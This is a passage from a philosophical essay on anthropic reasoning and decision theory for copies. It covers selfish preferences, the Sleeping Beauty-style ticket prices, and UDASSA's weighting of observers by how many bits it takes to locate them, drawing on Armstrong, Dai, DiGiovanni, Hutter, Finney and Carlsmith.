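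Now suppose a huge number of copies of you do the same, each with a calculator, and you care about their total winnings. If the statement is true, 99% of them see "true" and win $1 each. If it is false, the 1% who see "true" lose $1,000 each. With probabilities of 99% and 1%, the bet seems to gain 0.99 × $0.99 − 0.01 × $10, or about $0.88 averaged over all copies. But this mistakenly uses the calculator's answer twice, first to raise the probability to 99% and then to work out how many copies would bet. With the original probability of 50%, the bet loses about $4.50 per copy.

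Restricted concern avoids this mistake. Somebody sees "true" whether or not the statement is true, so the agent rules out neither possibility and keeps its original probability of 50%. The calculator's answer affects its decision only by changing how many copies' bets it counts.

The minimal rule excludes universes that contain nobody in your position, but it doesn't count how many such people the other universes contain. In an example from DiGiovanni, ten people sit in separate cubicles while God tosses a coin. On heads, one person picked at random gets a red jacket, and on tails, all ten do. Everyone with a red jacket can take a bet that wins $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails. If you have a red jacket, both universes contain somebody in your position, so the minimal rule leaves the probability of heads at 50%. Counting only your own winnings, the bet then seems to gain $2 on average. But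 before the toss, planning to take the bet if you got a red jacket would have lost you $0.25 on average, because you had a 1/20 chance of winning $5 and a 1/2 chance of losing $1. To avoid this loss, you need either to update on having the jacket or to count the winnings of the others who have one.

### Preferences that need the word "I"

Our scores cannot represent the preferences of an agent that counts only its own winnings. The value V(u, π) depends on the universe's whole history, but nothing in that history identifies which of two identical people is me.

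David Lewis gave the standard account of such attitudes in his 1979 paper "Attitudes De Dicto and De Se". He imagined two gods who know everything about their world that one can say without using "I". One lives on the tallest mountain and the other lives on the coldest. Neither knows which god he is, so each lacks some knowledge that is not about what their world is like. Lewis concluded that to believe something is to attribute a property to oneself, such as being the god on the tallest mountain. He treated desires the same way.

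To express a selfish preference, we therefore have to assign values to centred universes, which are histories with one observer marked as "me". If the coin lands tails, the history in which only the person in room 1 gets a chocolate is a single universe, but it is good by that person's selfish preferences and worthless by the other person's.

Armstrong compares selfish copies to two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries. The nationalists express their preference in the same words but want different things. Likewise, two copies who each want everything for themselves are psychologically identical but disagree about which outcome is better.

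Restricted concern also refers to "me", but on the present-observations definition we can replace that word with a description. The agent cares about every universe that contains somebody with these observations, and about everyone in those universes. Both copies on tails fit the description, so they have the same preferences.

This changes if "me" means one particular person. In a comment on Beluga's post *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, a reader defines an operation that turns any set of values into a restricted version. The new value of a universe is the old value if I exist there, and zero if I don't. The reader then takes "I" to be whoever occupies one particular room, say room 1. On heads, the machine is equally likely to put its single person in either room, so there is a universe with weight 1/4 in which room 1 is empty and "I" do not exist. An agent that sums winnings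 but ignores this universe gives buying the score

¼ × 0 + ¼ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 5x/4,

so it should pay up to 4/5. For this agent, the price that looked like double counting is correct.

An agent with unrestricted concern and the same way of summing pays up to 2/3, so the two kinds of concern give different answers for any price between 2/3 and 4/5. When room 1 is empty, the person in room 2 still makes the same choice as I would and loses the price of the ticket, but restricted concern doesn't count that loss. The same kind of omission caused trouble in the counterfactual mugging. If "me" is defined by present observations, the loss in room 2 is counted.

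### What should a selfish copy pay?

Armstrong at first argued that a purely selfish copy should pay up to 1/2, as would an agent that averages the copies' gains. He reasoned that giving 1 to every copy is worth 1 to either of them, whereas on tails it is worth 2 to an agent that adds up the copies' gains.

Beluga argued for 2/3 instead, by imagining a gnome in each room who was there before the toss and who adopts the goals of any person who appears. A person appears in a given gnome's room half the time if the coin lands heads, and every time if it lands tails. A gnome who sees a person should therefore assign tails a probability of 2/3 and advise a selfish person to pay up to 2/3. The gnome is updating in the ordinary way, and Beluga saw no reason for the person to reject its advice.

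In the discussion, Armstrong objected that the gnomes change the problem. If the coin also determined how many gnomes there were, so that each one always saw a person, the same reasoning would give 1/2. Beluga replied that the gnomes are useful only because they exist whatever happens, so their number must not depend on the coin.

In his 2017 paper, Armstrong accepts both answers, each for a different kind of selfishness. On heads, the machine creates either Sleeping Beauty or Snow White, with equal chance, and on tails, it creates both. The table shows how Sleeping Beauty values buying a ticket at price x.

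| What happens | Weight | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x |
| Heads, Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x |

A physically selfish Sleeping Beauty cares only about one particular body, so she doesn't mind if Snow White loses money. Buying at price x scores ½ − 3x/4 for her, so she pays up to 2/3. A psychologically selfish Beauty counts whoever exists on heads as herself, because that person would be exactly like her. Buying then scores ½ − x, so she pays up to 1/2.

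The gnome's advice therefore suits only the physically selfish copy. It assumes there was a real chance that "I" would not exist if the coin landed heads, and the psychologically selfish copy denies this. Armstrong thinks we should derive a useful notion of identity from agents' preferences, not the other way round. He also doubts that selfishness is a stable idea, since agents who could change their definition of it would have a motive to do so.

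An example from an online discussion, adapted here to copies, makes the price of 1/2 harder to defend. After a coin toss, someone tells 99 of your 100 copies how the coin landed and lies to the remaining one. You hear "heads". It seems obvious that you should pay up to 0.99 for a ticket that pays 1 on heads. But both universes contain a copy who heard "heads", so if you count only copies with exactly your present observations as yourself, and average over them, you pay only 1/2. In a large enough universe, somebody makes every observation, so such an agent would never learn anything from evidence. To avoid this, a psychologically selfish agent has to average over all 100 copies, including those who heard something different.

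### Ethics in place of belief

In *Torture vs Dust vs the Presumptuous Philosopher*, Dai says that updateless decision theory "converts anthropic reasoning problems into ethical problems". He turns the presumptuous philosopher into a choice between spending a dollar on the experiment and skipping it on the assumption that the larger universe is real. If that assumption is wrong, a power plant will blow up and kill someone. An updateless agent keeps the two theories at 50% each, but if the larger universe is real, a trillion times as many people make the same choice. Skipping the experiment therefore saves a trillion people a dollar each for every person it kills.

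Whether to skip it then depends on whether many tiny benefits can outweigh a death, which is a question about values. Dai thought that people who are sure of their ethics could use this connection to decide what to believe about such cases, and that people who are sure of their beliefs could use it to correct their ethics. Alternatively, one might argue that ethics and beliefs should not be so closely connected. Dai said he had gone back and forth between adjusting his ethics and adjusting his beliefs.

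One reader replied that he did not care about possible worlds other than the one he was actually in, so he "may as well have updated" on his existence. He also wanted to pay the dollar, and took this as a sign that he rejected self-indication. Only the first of these attitudes is restricted concern, and it does not determine whether he should pay, because he would exist under both theories. Whether he should pay also depends on whether he thinks a loss counts for more because more people share it.

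Dai answered that someone who expects situations like the counterfactual mugging would want their future self to care about other worlds. Another reader pointed out that "the world I am actually in" is hard to define, because nobody has enough information to tell exactly which world that is.

DiGiovanni rejects settling such questions through choices, arguing that beliefs need grounds of their own. The objection about double counting applies only to agents that treat their copies' choices as linked to their own and care about what happens to those copies. If I were unsure about decision theory, or partly selfish, I would have to adjust my beliefs about the coin accordingly. He knows of no other subject where it makes sense for beliefs about the world to depend on one's values in this way.

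He also denies that the bookmaker's guaranteed profit shows that Sleeping Beauty's beliefs are wrong. If she can commit herself on Sunday, she has nothing to update on yet and can resolve to take only the first bet. If she has made no commitment, then on waking she thinks tails is likely enough to make the second bet worth taking. He takes the same position in *Against dynamic consistency*, and people who think an earlier self's plan has authority will reject it here too. He adds that even agents that use the minimal rule can end up with a sure loss when people make the same choice after slightly different observations.

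Dai asked DiGiovanni in the comments about his wider views. DiGiovanni said he thinks only one world is real, and that forming a belief doesn't seem to him like deciding how much to care about different worlds. He does not care about worlds that might have existed because "the real world has its own problems to fix".

His later essay *How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026) argues more generally against deriving beliefs from choices. He imagines a friend who feels strongly that he should play a new dice game, cannot work out the odds, and so assigns higher probabilities to the results that would make him win. Someone who accepts self-indication only because 2/3 seems like the right price for the ticket makes a similar mistake.

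But Armstrong does not infer a probability from the price. He calculates the price from the coin's ordinary odds and the agent's values. His method leaves out expectation. Suppose one of the copies is about to open a door and see whether somebody is in the next room. Whether she adds up welfare or averages it seems irrelevant to how strongly she should expect to find someone there. Armstrong would answer that our ideas about expectation come from a world without duplicates, so we should not trust them here.

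DiGiovanni's alternative does give her something to expect, but it allows more than one answer. He splits the chance that she has certain observations in a given universe into the chance that she exists there and the chance that, if she does, she is one of the observers who have them. If she was certain to exist in any universe with suitable conditions, this leads to self-sampling, and she should give tails a probability of 1/2. If she was more likely to exist where there are more observers, it leads to self-indication, and she should give tails 2/3. DiGiovanni finds both defensible and also has some sympathy for the minimal rule.

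## Does it matter where in a universe I am?

A short program can run every other program by alternating between them. It runs a step of the first program, then a step each of the first two, then a step each of the first three, and so on. If it instead tried to finish each program before starting the next, the first one that never halts would block the rest. By alternating, it eventually runs every step of every program. If every universe is produced by some program, this one produces all of them.

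This is a problem for an agent that cares only about universes that contain it. Hutter guesses in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* that a program for the known laws of physics would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 characters, and that the shortest version might be a tenth as long, or 16,000 bits. A program that runs every possible program would be much shorter. If it takes 1,000 bits, the universe it produces counts 2¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ times as much as ours. That universe contains the agent and everybody else whom any program could produce, including the creatures in Garrabrant's Game of Life world, so caring only about universes that contain oneself excludes almost nobody. The agent also can't use simplicity weights to decide how much each of these people counts, because the weights apply to whole universes and all of these people live in the same one.

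In a comment on Garrabrant's post, Raiden concluded that every universe must be simple, since each is part of a simple one. Garrabrant answered that a simple thing can contain more complicated things, because it takes extra bits to specify which part to look at. Raiden replied that the complicated universes still couldn't be less significant, since simple ones contain them. Garrabrant said that a world of many people can matter more than any one of those people.

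Hutter gives an extreme example of the extra bits. A tiny program can print all the whole numbers in binary, one after another (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on), and the resulting string contains every finite history. But to find the history 1011, you have to know that it is the eleventh number, and eleven in binary is 1011. Specifying the position takes as many bits as writing out the history itself, so using the short program doesn't make the full description any shorter.

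Directions to our universe within the program that runs everything have to include the program for our universe. Reaching our universe this way takes 1,000 + 16,000 bits, compared with 16,000 if we run its program directly. If we count the bits in the directions, the copy of our universe inside the program that runs everything gets only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ times the weight of our universe on its own.

The same discount applies to every universe inside the big one, so the agent's choices stay the same. Its restricted score becomes Mine(π) + 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ × All(π), and where Mine and All rank policies in the same order, this sum does too. The agent's preferences do change slightly, because it now hopes, very faintly, that the Game of Life creatures survive.

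### Can we ignore the program that runs everything?

In a later online exchange, Dai argued that nobody could rule out hypotheses of this kind, and that together they will always have enough weight to matter in decisions. He thought that an infinite collection can be simpler than most of its members on any standard of simplicity that does not penalise size. Our own universe already looks too wasteful for such a penalty to be plausible.

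Cole Wyeth, who was writing a doctorate on the mathematics of program length, found this circular. If we measure simplicity by how easily a universal machine can do something, then running every program on that machine is bound to look simple. He also thought the longer directions needed to locate an observer in the bigger universe cancel out its gain in simplicity. He still put the chance that we live in some such collection at about a third, though he suspected a much better-informed reasoner could rule it out.

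Raiden had also suggested that simple universes matter more because more of the other universes contain simulations of them. Garrabrant had objected that this was also circular. Saying what most universes contain already requires a way of weighting them, and if that weighting favours simplicity, the argument assumes what it was meant to explain.

Dai and Wyeth were mainly discussing whether such a collection is real. For an agent that only wants to know what to do, that question matters less than the length of the directions needed to locate a copy, because the copies inside the big universe have the same histories as the originals.

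### Weighting observers by their address

If we weight a universe by the number of bits needed to specify it, we can also count the bits needed to locate a person within it. This is the idea behind UDASSA, short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption". Dai proposed it on a mailing list, and Paul Christiano arrived at it independently in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* (2011).

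Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* applies the weights to observer-moments, which are stretches of one observer's experience too short for any noticeable change. The weight of an observer-moment is the chance that a random program prints a description of it. Finney suspects that most of this weight comes from programs with two parts, one that produces a universe and one that picks out the observer. Each such program contributes

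2^(−(K(u) + L)),

where K(u) is the length of the shortest program for the universe u, and L is the location cost, the number of bits needed to point to the observer once we have the universe.

Suppose two universes, G and H, both contain an observer with my present experience.

| Universe | Bits for the universe | Location cost | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| H | 110 | 20 | 130 |

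G is simpler than H, so it counts 1,024 times as much when whole universes are weighted by simplicity. But G is large and hard to search, so locating me in it takes a longer description. When the weights include the length of that description, my observer-moment in H counts 1,024 times as much as the one in G. If one policy earns me 1 unit in G and another earns me 1 unit in H, weighting whole universes favors the first policy, while weighting observer-moments favors the second.

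The weights of copies add up. If G contained 1,024 observers with my experience, each taking 40 bits to locate, their combined weight would equal that of the one in H. But if the directions are self-delimiting, the weights of all the places in a universe can't add up to more than the universe's own weight, so even infinitely many copies in G would have a combined weight of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

The limit also reduces how strongly Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher can favour theories with more observers. If a universe has a trillion times as many observers, picking one from the list takes about 40 more bits, which roughly cancels the effect of the extra copies of me.

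*Problems with the Universal Distribution* (Finney 2005) draws some bold predictions from this. The universe should not be much bigger than human existence requires, and there should not be vastly more aliens than humans, or vastly more people in the future than are alive today. A bigger universe, or that many aliens or future people, would make us harder to find.

### Hutter's use of location

Hutter calculates how many bits it takes to locate a person in our universe. He numbers all the stars that have ever existed, about 3 × 10²², so picking out the Sun takes 75 bits. Picking out the Earth from eight planets takes 3 more, and picking out one person from 7 billion takes another 33, for a total of 111 bits. Picking out one second of an 80-year life would add about 31.

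These numbers are small compared with 16,000 bits of physics, but each bit halves the weight. A universe with only one star would not need the 75 bits, so if its program were less than 75 bits longer than ours, people like us would have more weight there. On UDASSA, seeing other stars is therefore surprising unless leaving them out would add at least 75 bits to the program.

Hutter adds the same two lengths as UDASSA, but uses the sum to choose between physical theories. Among the theories that reproduce everything an observer has seen so far, he selects the one for which the universe's program and the program that extracts the observer's experience are shortest together, and uses it to predict what the observer will see next. For example, placing the Sun at the centre of the solar system added 3 bits to specify which planet is ours, and some more to convert the astronomers' tables, but it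 shortened the universe's program by more than that. The total for a program that runs everything is always longer, by a fixed number of bits, than the total for the best theory it contains, so he never selects it.

So Hutter's location penalties are part of a method of prediction, and he doesn't suggest that anyone should care less about people who are hard to locate. UDASSA's weights, like simplicity weights, can represent either belief or caring.

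### Everyone, my universe, or only me

An agent might care about all universes, about the whole of any universe that contains it, or only about the places where it is in those universes. Suppose universe A has weight 1/2 and contains me and a neighbour. Universe C has weight 1/4 and contains neither of us, but somebody there has a life worth 100. I can keep something worth 10 to me or give it to my neighbour, to whom it is worth 30.

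| What I care about | Keep | Give | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in all universes | 30 | 40 | Give |
| Everyone in universes that contain me | 5 | 15 | Give |
| Only the places where I am | 5 | 0 | Keep |

The first two rows agree because of the cancelling proof. The last row is ordinary egoism, and the proof does not apply to it because my choice affects my neighbour. It would apply only if I affected nobody else.

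Discounting people by location is separate from choosing among these three scopes. An agent can care about everybody and still give less weight to people who are harder to point to. Suppose pointing to my neighbour takes 2 bits more than pointing to me, so her benefits get a quarter of the weight of mine. If something is worth 10 to me and 30 to her, her 30 counts as 7.5 and I keep it. If it is worth 50 to her, her 50 counts as 12.5 and I give it to her, whereas an egoist would still keep it.

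The first two rows would still agree with each other, because the proof also works if we attach fixed weights to people instead of universes.

### Where does one universe end?

Hutter concludes that there is no hard distinction between a universe and a multiverse. The string of binary numbers could be a collection of histories or a single strange world in which everything happens somewhere. Similarly, we can call all quantum branches together one universe, or call each branch a separate universe.

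If weights apply to whole universes, the answer can change what an agent should do. Suppose universes D and E each have a 50-bit program, and D branches ten times, into two equal branches each time, for a total of 1,024. One policy is worth 1 in every branch of D and nothing in E. The other is worth 100 in E and nothing in D.

If D is one universe and we add up the good in all its branches, the first policy is worth 1,024 and the second 100. If each branch is its own universe, its program needs 10 extra bits to specify which way each branching went, so the branch counts 1/1,024 as much. The first policy is then worth 1, and the agent should choose the second.

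Counting the bits needed to specify a location removes this dependence. If the branches are parts of one universe, specifying a branch takes 10 bits. If they are separate universes, each universe's program contains those 10 bits instead. The total is the same, and the second policy is better either way.

The boundary still determines whose welfare a restricted agent cares about. Some branches split off long before the agent's birth and contain only strangers, whom the agent cares about only if the branches form one universe. This usually makes no difference to the agent's choices, by the cancelling proof, but an agent that averages welfare would first have to decide whether to include the strangers.

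### Finney's worry about branching worlds

Ten branchings are not a problem, but a universe under the many-worlds interpretation splits at every quantum event. Finney worried that the directions for locating an observer in it would be enormously long, so the universe would add essentially nothing to our weight. He credits Dai with noticing this first.

He thought of several solutions but found none of them very attractive. Perhaps most branches contain us, the same particular people, contrary to appearances. Or perhaps many-worlds is false, and nearly all our weight comes from universes where only one outcome of each quantum event happens. He noted that this would be odd, since a theory of many universes would count against the many-worlds interpretation.

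But giving up branching does not save any bits if the outcomes are truly random. A program for a single random history has to list the outcomes, and Hutter counts them too. If a theory gives what we observe probability P, he adds |log₂ P| bits to its length, or one bit per fair coin toss. The program stays short only if a small generator produces outcomes that merely look random. Finney accepted this and concluded that we would then live in a deterministic universe where a small seed had determined everyone's birth before the Big Bang.

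Having to specify a branch may also reduce my weight less than Finney feared. Suppose a million quantum events each have two equally likely outcomes, but only 1,000 of them affect what I now experience. Specifying a single branch takes a million bits, which gives it a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. But the other 999,000 events can go either way, so 2⁹⁹⁹⁰⁰⁰ branches contain my observer-moment. The weights of these copies add up to 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so only the events that affect my experience reduce its weight.

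Those 1,000 bits still favour a universe with a hidden generator if the generator's program and seed together add fewer than 1,000 bits. This hardly matters for most decisions, because an agent that cannot work out the generator has to treat its outcomes as random.

Christiano hoped to use the problem to test this kind of multiverse, by checking whether the number of ways to point to an observer-moment would yield the quantum probabilities. He would trust this kind of multiverse more if it did, and tentatively reject it if it did not.

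### People in numbered rooms

Joe Carlsmith's main objection concerns people who differ only in their location. Suppose a million identical people, all called Joe, are in white rooms numbered from 1 to 1,000,000, and the shortest way to specify one of them is to give his room number in binary. Room 1 takes one digit and room 10 takes four. On Carlsmith's machine, each digit divides the weight by three, so Joe 1 gets 27 times as much weight as Joe 10.

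If the weights are beliefs, each Joe should expect to find a low number on his door. Carlsmith turns this into a bet for someone who wakes once in room 1 and once in room 2, without remembering the other waking. Each time, this person assigns a probability of 75% to being in room 1, so a bet that wins $30 in room 1 and loses $70 in room 2 seems to gain $5 on average. The person therefore accepts the bet both times and loses $40 in total.

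If the weights instead express how much we care about each person, nobody has to expect anything strange, but the weights look like prejudice. Carlsmith imagines explaining to Joe 100 that you gave Joe 1 a lollipop rather than saving Joe 100's arm because of their room numbers. He compares this to caring more about people with blond hair. Simplicity weights face a similar complaint, that they are unfair to people in complicated universes, but this one is harder to answer because the Joes live in the same world under the same laws.

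Carlsmith grants that room numbers are probably not the shortest way to point to someone, but he also complains that nobody knows what the shortest way is. He imagines that God creates ten people if a coin lands heads and ninety if it lands tails, in rooms that also differ in their hats, pigeons and prime numbers. The self-indication assumption gives heads a probability of 1/10, and self-sampling gives it 1/2. To get an answer from UDASSA, we would need to know whether the shortest way to point to someone uses the hats, the pigeons or something else. If it amounts to "pick one of the people at random", the answer may be close to 1/2. Carlsmith thinks that people who use the theory are mostly guessing, and may guess whatever they already wanted to believe.

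One could reply that an agent who does not know the shortest directions should treat the Joes alike. Carlsmith finds this reasonable for people in the same world, but it does not help much with the coin, since the agent still has to compare worlds with different numbers of people.

He also doubts that the shortest program for someone's experience has to build a universe and then search it. A commenter under Christiano's post had similarly argued that if only the observer's mental state matters, the shortest description might leave out the universe and make solipsism the favoured theory. Christiano answered that a brain is very complicated to describe directly, and that stating some simple laws and pointing to the brain takes fewer bits. The commenter doubted that this holds for everyone, and asked whether all of general relativity and quantum mechanics is really implicit in the mind of Socrates.

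### Why not count every place equally?

The case for unequal weights is strongest when there are infinitely many rooms. As with infinitely many universes, the weights cannot all be equal, so some Joes have to count for more than others. Carlsmith acknowledges that this is the theory's main attraction. *Infinite ethics and the limits of impartiality* (2026) makes a related argument, without appealing to programs, that a rational person who wants only what is best for each of infinitely many individuals must care about some of them more than others.

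This weakens the charge of prejudice, but it gives no reason to favour low room numbers in particular, and it doesn't apply when there are only a million Joes. Carlsmith finds it ad hoc to count people equally only when their number is finite, since you would have to know whether there are infinitely many rooms before comparing any two.

Dai gave up UDASSA before he developed updateless decision theory. In *against UD+ASSA, part 2* (2007), he objected that UDASSA depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine and leaves out the parts of mathematics that no program can produce.

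His updateless agent compares whole histories, so it doesn't need to work out which observer it is. A location penalty applies only if the agent's own values give unequal weight to the people in those histories, so an agent that counts everyone in a finite universe equally can leave it out.
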